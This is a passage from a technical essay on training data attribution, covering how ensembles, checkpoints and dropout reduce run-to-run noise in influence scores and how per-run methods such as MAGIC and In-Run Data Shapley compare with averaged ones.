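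Averaging five checkpoints gave a lower LDS than averaging three new runs. With new runs, the LDS grew roughly with the square root of $E$, the fastest growth the noise model allows, which suggests that a single member's scores were mostly noise. Judged by that growth, three checkpoints matched 1.9 runs and five matched 2.4. Both values fit a $\rho$ of about 0.28. At that $\rho$, one run's checkpoints would match at most 3.6 runs, with an LDS of about 0.23, however many were averaged.

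However, some of this noise comes from TRAK's random matrix rather than from training. When Deng and colleagues scored the same finished network with ten different random matrices and averaged the results, the LDS rose from 0.122 to 0.210, higher than with five checkpoints. Using 25 matrices raised it only to 0.217, so ten had already removed most of the noise from this source. TRAK normally draws a new matrix for each member, which may be the main reason the checkpoints helped.

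f-INE also collects many measurements from one run, and Panda and colleagues acknowledge that measurements from successive steps are not strictly independent. Subtracting the trend that all examples share can't remove an error that stays attached to one image throughout the run, which is the kind that produces the floor.

### Averaging scores, ranks or appearances

The engineer could combine runs by averaging each image's scores, averaging its ranks, or counting how often it appears in the top $k$. The image ranked most influential can depend on the method, as in this invented example with five images and three runs.

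| Image | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average score | Average rank | Times in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 2 | 11.3 | 3.0 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 9 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 0 |

Image A has the highest average score because of a single run. B has the best average rank although it never comes first, and C comes first most often. Dividing each run's scores by their standard deviation before averaging would put C narrowly ahead of B.

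Averaging ranks instead of raw scores prevents runs with unusually large scores from dominating the average, which makes ranks attractive for influence functions. But ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores. An image far ahead of all the others in every run gets the same average rank as one that is always barely ahead. Standardized scores keep the gaps and still give each run a similar weight.

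Counts of appearances are easy to interpret because they can be compared with chance. Suppose the engineer collects the top ten images from each of 20 runs. If the lists were random, on average fewer than one image would appear in two or more of them, and an image would almost never appear in three. Even if every list were drawn at random from only the 5,000 images in the query's class, about four images would appear at least twice, and the expected number appearing three or more times would be 0.05. But counts are coarse, since three runs allow only four values. Even with 20 runs, if an image's true rate of appearance is 50%, the estimated rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

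Two training examples can also have the same average score but different effects across runs. Panda and colleagues describe a case in which removing one example raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run, while removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Someone who plans to retrain once would do better to remove the first example, but someone who trains many models and keeps the best one would benefit more from removing the second. Looking at the scores from all runs, or at the number of runs in which each example ranks highly, would reveal the difference.

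TRAK combines its members in yet another way. Its score is the product of a similarity term, $K_i$, and the network's remaining doubt about the training example, $Q_i=1-p_i$. Park and colleagues average the two factors separately and then multiply the averages, mainly for numerical stability:

$$\bar K_i\,\bar Q_i=\frac{1}{E^2}\sum_{s}\sum_{t}K_i(s)\,Q_i(t).$$

With five members, multiplying the average similarity by the average doubt gives the average product over all 25 pairings of one member's similarity with any member's doubt, so a single run in which both are extreme has less weight. It can also lose information. If the similarity is 2 in one run and 0 in the other, and the doubt is 0.9 and 0.1, the average of the two runs' products is 0.9, but the product of the averages is 0.5. The difference is the covariance between similarity and doubt, which may be noise or a real feature of the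 training process.

Park and colleagues also train each network in the ensemble on a different random half of the data, to handle duplicates better. If two photographs are identical, about half of these subsets contain exactly one of them, and in the networks trained on those subsets, that copy matters. TRAK therefore estimates an image's average effect over many smaller training sets, not the effect of removing it from the full training set.

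### What averaging does for accuracy

Averaging reduces noise but leaves any systematic error in place. The accuracy of an ensemble is $\operatorname{corr}(u,t)\sqrt{r_E}$, so compared with a single run it improves by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{r_E}{r}}=\sqrt{\frac{E}{1+(E-1)r}}.$$

Averaging helps the least reliable methods most. With 20 runs, accuracy rises by 163% if the reliability $r$ is 0.1, by 38% if it is 0.5 and by 5% if it is 0.9. The gradient cosine on MNIST has a reliability of 0.93, so averaging over any number of runs could raise its accuracy by no more than about 4%.

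*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* uses the same relation to forecast the LDS of a large ensemble from a small one. If $c$ is the ratio of noise to signal in a single member's predictions, and $K$ members have already been tested, then

$$\text{LDS}_E\approx \text{LDS}_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}.$$

Vary and colleagues estimate $c$ from the differences between members. Subtracting one member's predictions from another's cancels the signal, and the variance of what remains is twice the noise variance. If two members together have an LDS of 0.20 and $c$ is 4, the forecast LDS is 0.32 for 20 members and 0.35 for an unlimited number, so training hundreds of models would hardly be worthwhile.

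They tested the forecast on ResNet-9, BERT and GPT-2 with several attribution methods. Forecasts from two members came within 0.008 of the measured LDS on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. The exception was TRAK with one model per member on CIFAR-10, where the scores varied so much that the forecast needed five members. These LDS values include the correction for noise in the retraining targets.

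There is a useful link between this forecast and the reproducibility of a ranking. Most methods predict a subset's output by adding up the scores of its examples. Over random subsets of a fixed size, the variance of such a sum is proportional to the variance of the scores themselves. It follows that

$$c=\frac{1-r}{r},$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between two runs' scores, provided both runs have the same spread. The engineer can therefore work out how much accuracy averaging would add before she retrains any network on a subset. She still can't tell how accurate the method is to begin with.

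TRAK depends heavily on averaging. Park and colleagues tested it with ensembles of 1 to 100 models on CIFAR-2, a two-class part of CIFAR-10, and a single model had an LDS of 0.096. The table shows their main results. For those, TRAK used larger gradient vectors and set small scores to zero, so the 0.203 for five models is only roughly comparable with the 0.096. Datamodels, the other method in the table, learn the scores from the outputs of thousands of models trained on random subsets of the data. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

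| Data | TRAK: models | TRAK: time on one graphics processor | TRAK: LDS | Datamodels: models | Datamodels: LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5 | 3 minutes | 0.203 | 1,000 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 20 minutes | 0.271 | 5,000 | 0.199 |
| QNLI | 10 | 11 hours | 0.416 | 20,000 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 49 hours | 0.188 | 30,000 | 0.145 |

Datamodels can overtake TRAK with even more training. The best length for TRAK's gradient vectors grew with the number of models. Short vectors seem to suppress some noise but lose detail, and suppressing noise this way matters less with a large ensemble. An engineer who tunes the vector length on one model and then trains 20 may therefore choose vectors that are too short.

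Averaging does not make a method accurate if it has a large systematic error. TracIn reached an LDS of only 0.056 on CIFAR-10 with 20 models. Averaging representer point scores over 20 networks gave a top-10% overlap of 83% on handwritten letters, but the averaged scores still failed to pick out the planted letters.

### Cheaper members

Training is usually the most compute-intensive part of making an ensemble, so Deng and colleagues tried to get several members out of each trained model. To make a dropout ensemble, they switch off a random tenth of the units in certain layers of a trained network, compute the scores, and repeat this with other random selections. Five networks with dropout had a higher LDS than 25 without it on MNIST and CIFAR-2. On a model that generates piano music, one network with dropout did better than ten without it.

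Much of TRAK's gain from dropout copies comes from the new random matrix used with each copy. On MNIST, five ordinary networks had an LDS of 0.275, and five networks with 25 dropout copies each had 0.502. Using 25 matrices per network without dropout gave an LDS of 0.413, so the extra matrices account for about 60% of the gain. Dropout does help methods that have no random matrix, such as influence functions and the gradient dot product. For both, one network with dropout matched ten separate networks on MNIST.

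LoRA ensembles need a little more training. Deng and colleagues trained the music model for half of the usual time, then added small sets of new weights and trained each set on a random half of the data. One base model with three such additions was about as accurate as five separate models. It needed 78% less training time, 60% less time to compute the scores, and 80% fewer stored parameters.

Deng and colleagues conclude that ensemble members don't have to come from independent training runs. That holds for accuracy in their experiments, but they did not measure whether the rankings repeat. All dropout copies of one network share its initial weights and data order, so their errors should be correlated, like those of checkpoints from one run. The engineer could test whether the rankings repeat by building a dropout ensemble from each of two separate runs and comparing their lists of most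 influential examples.

Reducing the compute used for training can also increase the compute needed for scoring. Five networks with 25 dropout copies each require 125 rounds of scoring, compared with 25 rounds for 25 ordinary networks. Deng and colleagues roughly halve the scoring time for TRAK with a shortcut that uses dropout only for the factor $1-p_i$ and computes the gradients once per network. On MNIST, the shortcut needed 4.8 GB of memory for 25 copies instead of 0.3 GB.

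With language models, each member of an ensemble also needs its own set of stored gradients, which take time to load. Li and colleagues report that LoGRA took 211 seconds to score about 233,000 passages for 1,000 queries with one small GPT-2 model, and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. LoRIF's compressed gradients cut the total to 7 seconds. Ten members would take about 35 minutes with LoGRA and 70 seconds with LoRIF. Compression could therefore make an ensemble practical where only a single model was before, though all ten models would still have to be trained.

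### Choosing the number of runs

A pilot of three or four runs is enough for a first estimate. The engineer scores the images for a sample of queries, correlates the scores between runs for each query, and puts the result into the formula for $E$. She should do this for the less reliable queries as well as for the average, because those queries may need far more runs.

Small reliabilities make the estimate uncertain. If the pilot suggests that $r$ lies between 0.05 and 0.15, a target of 0.8 requires anywhere from 23 to 76 runs. It is safer to add runs in stages and test the result. At each stage she can split the runs into two halves, average each half, and compare the two top-ten lists. If the halves correlate at $R_{1/2}$, the average of all runs has a reliability of

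$$R=\frac{2R_{1/2}}{1+R_{1/2}}.$$

For the checkpoint TracIn scores on MNIST, the average over 20 networks correlated at 0.94 with the average over the other 20, so the average over all 40 should have a reliability of about 0.97. This estimate extrapolates only from 20 runs to 40, so it is less risky than one based on single runs.

She also has to decide how many checkpoints to score in each run. If training takes time $T$ and scoring one checkpoint takes time $S$, the noise for a given total time is lowest with about

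$$C=\sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)\,T}{\rho\,S}}$$

checkpoints per run. For $\rho=0.28$, this gives eight checkpoints if training takes 25 times as long as scoring, but only one or two if both take the same time. The formula also works for dropout copies and repeated random matrices, each with its own $\rho$.

The pilot accounts only for the sources of randomness that it varies. Karthikeyan and Søgaard would ideally average over other training settings too, but kept them fixed for simplicity. So an average over seeds may still change when someone retrains with another batch size.

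If the pilot correlations are indistinguishable from zero, the formula can't give a useful number of runs. This was the case for influence functions on handwritten letters, and averaging over 20 networks did not improve them. Changing the damping or the scoring method first and repeating the pilot on the same trained networks takes less compute than training more.

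## Is an average the right answer for one particular model?

Step-by-step TracIn gives most of the credit to whichever of two almost identical photographs the network trains on first. Suppose the loss on the query starts at 1, and photographs A and B each remove 80% of whatever loss remains. If A comes first, it lowers the loss to 0.2 and scores about 0.80, while B then lowers it to 0.04 and scores about 0.16. In a run where B comes first, the scores swap.

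Averaged over many runs, each photograph scores 0.48. This is a good answer to the procedure-level question of which images this way of training tends to rely on, because neither photograph is more useful than the other. But A did not lower the loss by 0.48 in any single run. A model-level question is about the one network that the engineer has deployed, and A lowered the loss five times as much as B when that network was trained. The disagreement between runs is noise for the procedure-level question, but it can reflect how the network learned, which matters for the model-level question.

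A question about a photograph's influence on one model can also mean two things. It can mean how much credit the photograph gets for lowering the loss, which depends on the order in which the model saw the photographs. It can also mean what would have happened without the photograph, which in this example doesn't depend on the order. Without A, photograph B would have lowered the loss from 1 to 0.2, so the final loss would be 0.2 instead of 0.04. Removing either photograph therefore raises the final loss by 0.16, whichever came first.

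### Averages and distributions over runs

Karthikeyan and Søgaard argue for the average. The change in loss at a training step depends on the example and the network's current state, so they define influence relative to that state. Averaging over the states training is likely to reach gives the expected influence, although they acknowledge that their sample of states may be biased.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* keeps the whole distribution of results. Let $P_D$ be the distribution of the query's output over training runs on the data set $D$, and $P_{D\setminus i}$ the distribution without example $i$. The distributional influence of the example is

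$$\text{DistInf}_i=\Delta\bigl(P_D,\,P_{D\setminus i}\bigr),$$

where $\Delta$ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the means, this is the average effect of removal. It can also be the change in variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the results have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Different measures of influence can rank training examples differently. In a small regression problem, example 30 had the largest effect on the mean prediction, but example 31 had the largest effect by Wasserstein distance. Removing example 31 shifted the mean only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions vary much more. On MNIST, the same approach found images whose removal made the results of different runs more alike. An engineer who wants repeatable training could use a list of such images, which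 a ranking by mean effect would not provide.

### Equal averages without an agreed order

Panda and colleagues base their definition of influence on a test that guesses, from one run's result, whether the training data included an example. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of results with and without the example, the trade-off function gives the lowest possible rate of misses for each permitted rate of false alarms:

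$$T(P,Q)(\alpha)=\inf\{\beta_\phi:\alpha_\phi\le\alpha\},$$

where $\alpha_\phi$ and $\beta_\phi$ are the false alarm and miss rates of a test $\phi$. If this function equals $f$, the example is $f$-influential. A lower curve means that the example's presence is easier to detect.

Their two harmful examples have the same average effect. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. If accuracy didn't vary for any other reason, the first removal would be detectable in every run and the second in only one out of ten. The first example matters more by that measure, but the Wasserstein distance used in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* ranks the second higher, at $\sqrt{0.1}=0.32$ compared with 0.10 for the first. Two definitions that both account for randomness can therefore disagree about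 which example matters more.

With ordinary variation between runs, even the test doesn't establish the order. If accuracy is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best possible test detects the two removals at the following rates.

| Permitted false alarms | Detects the certain 0.1-point gain | Detects the 1-point gain with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 11% |
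| 5% | 13% | 14% |
| 20% | 37% | 28% |
| 50% | 69% | 55% |

Someone who permits few false alarms would call the second example more influential, while someone who permits many would choose the first.

### Do many training steps restore an order?

Panda and colleagues argue that this ambiguity disappears in practice. If $P$ and $Q$ are normal distributions with the same spread, the whole curve is determined by a single number $\mu$, the distance between their means in standard deviations. Curves with different $\mu$ never cross, so any two can be ranked by $\mu$. Training consists of many small steps, and they show that combining many weak trade-off functions produces a normal one in the limit, much as adding many small random numbers produces a normal distribution. If an example has influence $\mu$ at each of $k$ steps, its influence on the whole run is at most $\mu\sqrt k$. For 10,000 steps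 with an influence of 0.01 each, the total is at most 1.

The words "at most" weaken the argument. The combined curve describes an observer who sees the network after every step, whereas the engineer sees only the final result, which contains less information. The theorem therefore orders only the upper limits, and the actual curves beneath them can still cross. For instance, if the initial weights determined whether an example mattered, and it mattered in one run out of ten, thousands of later steps would not make its effect normally distributed.

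The limit theorem also requires that no single step contributes much and that the total divergence between the two distributions stays finite. Panda and colleagues adapt the proof from differential privacy, which hides individual records by adding random noise. When the model is a neural network, this noise is usually added to every update. Ordinary training adds no such noise, so a batch that contains the example usually produces an update that no batch without it could produce. An observer who sees the weights can then tell with certainty that the batch contained the example. This makes the divergence infinite, so the theorem doesn't apply as it stands.

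Their algorithm, f-INE, also assumes that measurements from successive passes through the data can be treated as samples of training randomness. But if an example matters in one run out of ten, all the measurements come from a single run in which it either matters or doesn't, so no number of passes can be used to estimate the probability of 0.1.

The network also trains on the full data set throughout. For measurements "without the example", f-INE only leaves the example out of the batch used for the measurement, so neither collection of measurements comes from a network that never saw it. f-INE selected similar sets with different seeds, but that doesn't show that its scores equal the influence in the definition.

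Even an exact $\mu$ would measure how detectable an effect is, not how large it is. The same 0.1-point gain in accuracy has a $\mu$ of 0.5 if accuracy varies by 0.2 points between runs, and a $\mu$ of 2 if it varies by 0.05 points.

### Predicting a removal in one fixed run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, take the model-level side. They split the expected error of any prediction $\hat f$ into two parts:

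$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\hat f-f)^2\bigr]=\bigl(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f).$$

Here $f$ is the model's output after training on an altered data set, and the average is over seeds. A better attribution method can shrink only the first part, because the second comes from the seed. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second part by fixing the initial weights, the data order and all other random choices. The output then depends only on the data, so the question "what would this model have done without these examples?" has one correct answer.

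MAGIC gives every training example a weight $w_i$, which is 1 in the original run and 0 if the example is missing. The score is

$$\text{score}_i=-\left.\frac{\partial f(w)}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=1}.$$

When $f$ is the query's loss, a positive score again marks a helpful example. This derivative, called a metagradient, accounts for the entire training process, including how later steps amplify or shrink an early change. An algorithm called REPLAY computes it backwards from the last step to the first. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose training data for imitation learning, explains that storing the network after every step would take too much memory, so REPLAY recreates the missing states by rerunning the original updates from saved checkpoints. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one metagradient yields predictions for every possible subset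 of the data, because the scores of the removed examples add up.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained with the same seed. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the measured losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, because a derivative describes only small changes well.

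Part of the gap probably arises because TRAK and similar methods are designed to predict the average behaviour of new models, while this experiment measures the response for a single seed. Still, the experiment shows that effects are more predictable when the seed is fixed than when it varies.

MAGIC needs training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the change in the output. Many standard training recipes are not. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and starting from the result, but MAGIC then leaves out the data from those steps, which could be a serious omission. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, found a short period of high influence at the very start of training Pythia-410M, followed by a long period of low influence and a gradual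 rise towards the end. Choosing data carefully only during the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of doing so throughout.

They also define a narrower kind of removal, which takes an example out of one step and leaves the rest of the run's batches unchanged. The approximate effect of removing example $i$ from step $t$ is

$$\text{score}_i^{(t)}\approx \eta_t\, g_q(\theta_T)^{\top}\Bigl[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\Bigr]g_i(\theta_t),$$

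where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step $k$ and the product applies the later steps in order. An early text about quantum computing loses influence if many similar texts follow, because they teach the network the same thing. For photographs A and B, the larger gradient of the earlier one and its stronger shrinkage by later training would roughly cancel out, so both would get the same score. In general, two copies of an example can have different effects at different steps.

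### Dividing up the progress of one run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) instead divides credit among the training examples using the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value gives each member of a group a share of the group's success by averaging how much that member adds to every possible smaller group. Earlier versions for training data retrained the model on many subsets, which takes a lot of computation and describes only the average model. In-Run Data Shapley treats each training step as a separate game in which the examples in the batch are the players and the fall in the query's loss is the payoff. An example's value is the sum of its shares over the run.

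For a small step, the batch's effect is close to the sum of its examples' separate effects. A simple version of the method treats it as that sum, so an example adds the same amount to every group, and its shares add up to exactly its step-by-step TracIn score. A more precise version also accounts for interactions between examples in the same batch. On GPT-2, the simple version's error for a single step was generally below 10%, and the precise version's was below 4%. With enough memory, computing the simple version takes no longer than ordinary training.

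The Shapley value guarantees that two interchangeable examples get equal shares, but here the guarantee holds only within a step. If A and B are in the same batch, they get equal credit, but if they are in different batches, the earlier one can get five times as much. Each game also starts from the network as it was at that step, so the values describe what happened in the run and don't predict what the network would have become if an example had been missing from the start.

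Wang and colleagues say one advantage of In-Run Data Shapley is that its values are deterministic even when training is random. They are deterministic once a run is over, but a second run can produce very different values. The simple version of the method also has the low overlap between runs that Karthikeyan and Søgaard found for ideal TracIn.

### What a fixed seed leaves unanswered

An exact answer for one seed may be a poor guide to the answer for another. The leave-one-out rankings that Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured hardly agreed between seeds, and a method that was exact for each model would have reproduced those disagreements. Ilyas and Engstrom's main experiments compare MAGIC's predictions with models retrained using the same seed, so they don't show how much its rankings change between seeds.

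Averaging the answers for individual models can give an answer for the training procedure. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that applying a perfect single-model method to enough seeds gives a perfect average, but a perfect prediction of the average can't recover the answer for one model. Averaging is slow, however, because MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training for each query. An average over 20 seeds would take as long as 60 to 100 training runs for one photograph.

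Fixing the seed also leaves more than one way to train without a given example. MAGIC leaves the example's place in the batch empty, but it would be equally natural to move the later examples forward to fill it, and the same seed could then produce a different model.

### Choosing the question for the task

For data cleaning, the procedure-level question is usually the right one, because the engineer will train a new network on the cleaned data. If she plans to train once, the average effect is a reasonable guide. If she trains ten networks and keeps the best, the rest of the distribution matters too. Removing the example that gives a 1-point gain in only 10% of networks has a $1-0.9^{10}=65\%$ chance of producing that gain in at least one of the ten.

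Scores from a single run can still be good enough for coarse cleaning. In-Run Data Shapley gave negative values to about 16% of the Pile, a large collection of text, and Wang and colleagues report that training on the rest was faster and produced a better model. Many of the removed texts were visibly noisy, and texts like that probably harm most runs. The result is weaker evidence that single-run scores can identify ten ordinary photographs worth deleting.

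Explaining one model's output requires an answer about that model. If the engineer kept her seed, code and data order, she can replay the run and use MAGIC to find out which images would have to be removed from the training data for her network to classify the dog correctly. If she wants to know where the mistake came from, dividing credit among the training images is more informative, because each image in a group of similar ones can have a small removal score. Neither answer supports the claim that these images confuse networks in general.

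Auditing a released model is harder. The auditor wants to know which examples influenced that particular model, but MAGIC can't replay the training run if its batches and checkpoints no longer exist, and In-Run Data Shapley has to be computed during training. Training new models on the same data would show only which examples tend to be influential under that training procedure.

Influence functions require only the final weights and the data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves that, under certain conditions, the derivative through a whole training run approaches the influence function as training continues, except for a component along flat directions that can depend on the run's history. In a test on a data set about concrete, the correlation between the two reached about 90% late in training. But the proof assumes that training reaches a minimum. Wang and colleagues note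 in their work on data order that large language models are often trained on each text only once, so the order of the data may still matter when training stops.

The auditor shouldn't always use a model-level answer, even if one is available. Suppose photographs A and B are nearly the same but have different owners, and the developer pays the owners according to the photographs' influence. Payments based on the actual run would give one owner five times as much as the other because of a random shuffle, while payments based on the average would be equal. But if the dispute is about whether the released model learned from A at all, the average can't settle it, and the developer would need to have recorded the scores during training. To check that record, the auditor would also need some of the saved checkpoints and batches, so that she could rerun part of the training and compare the results.
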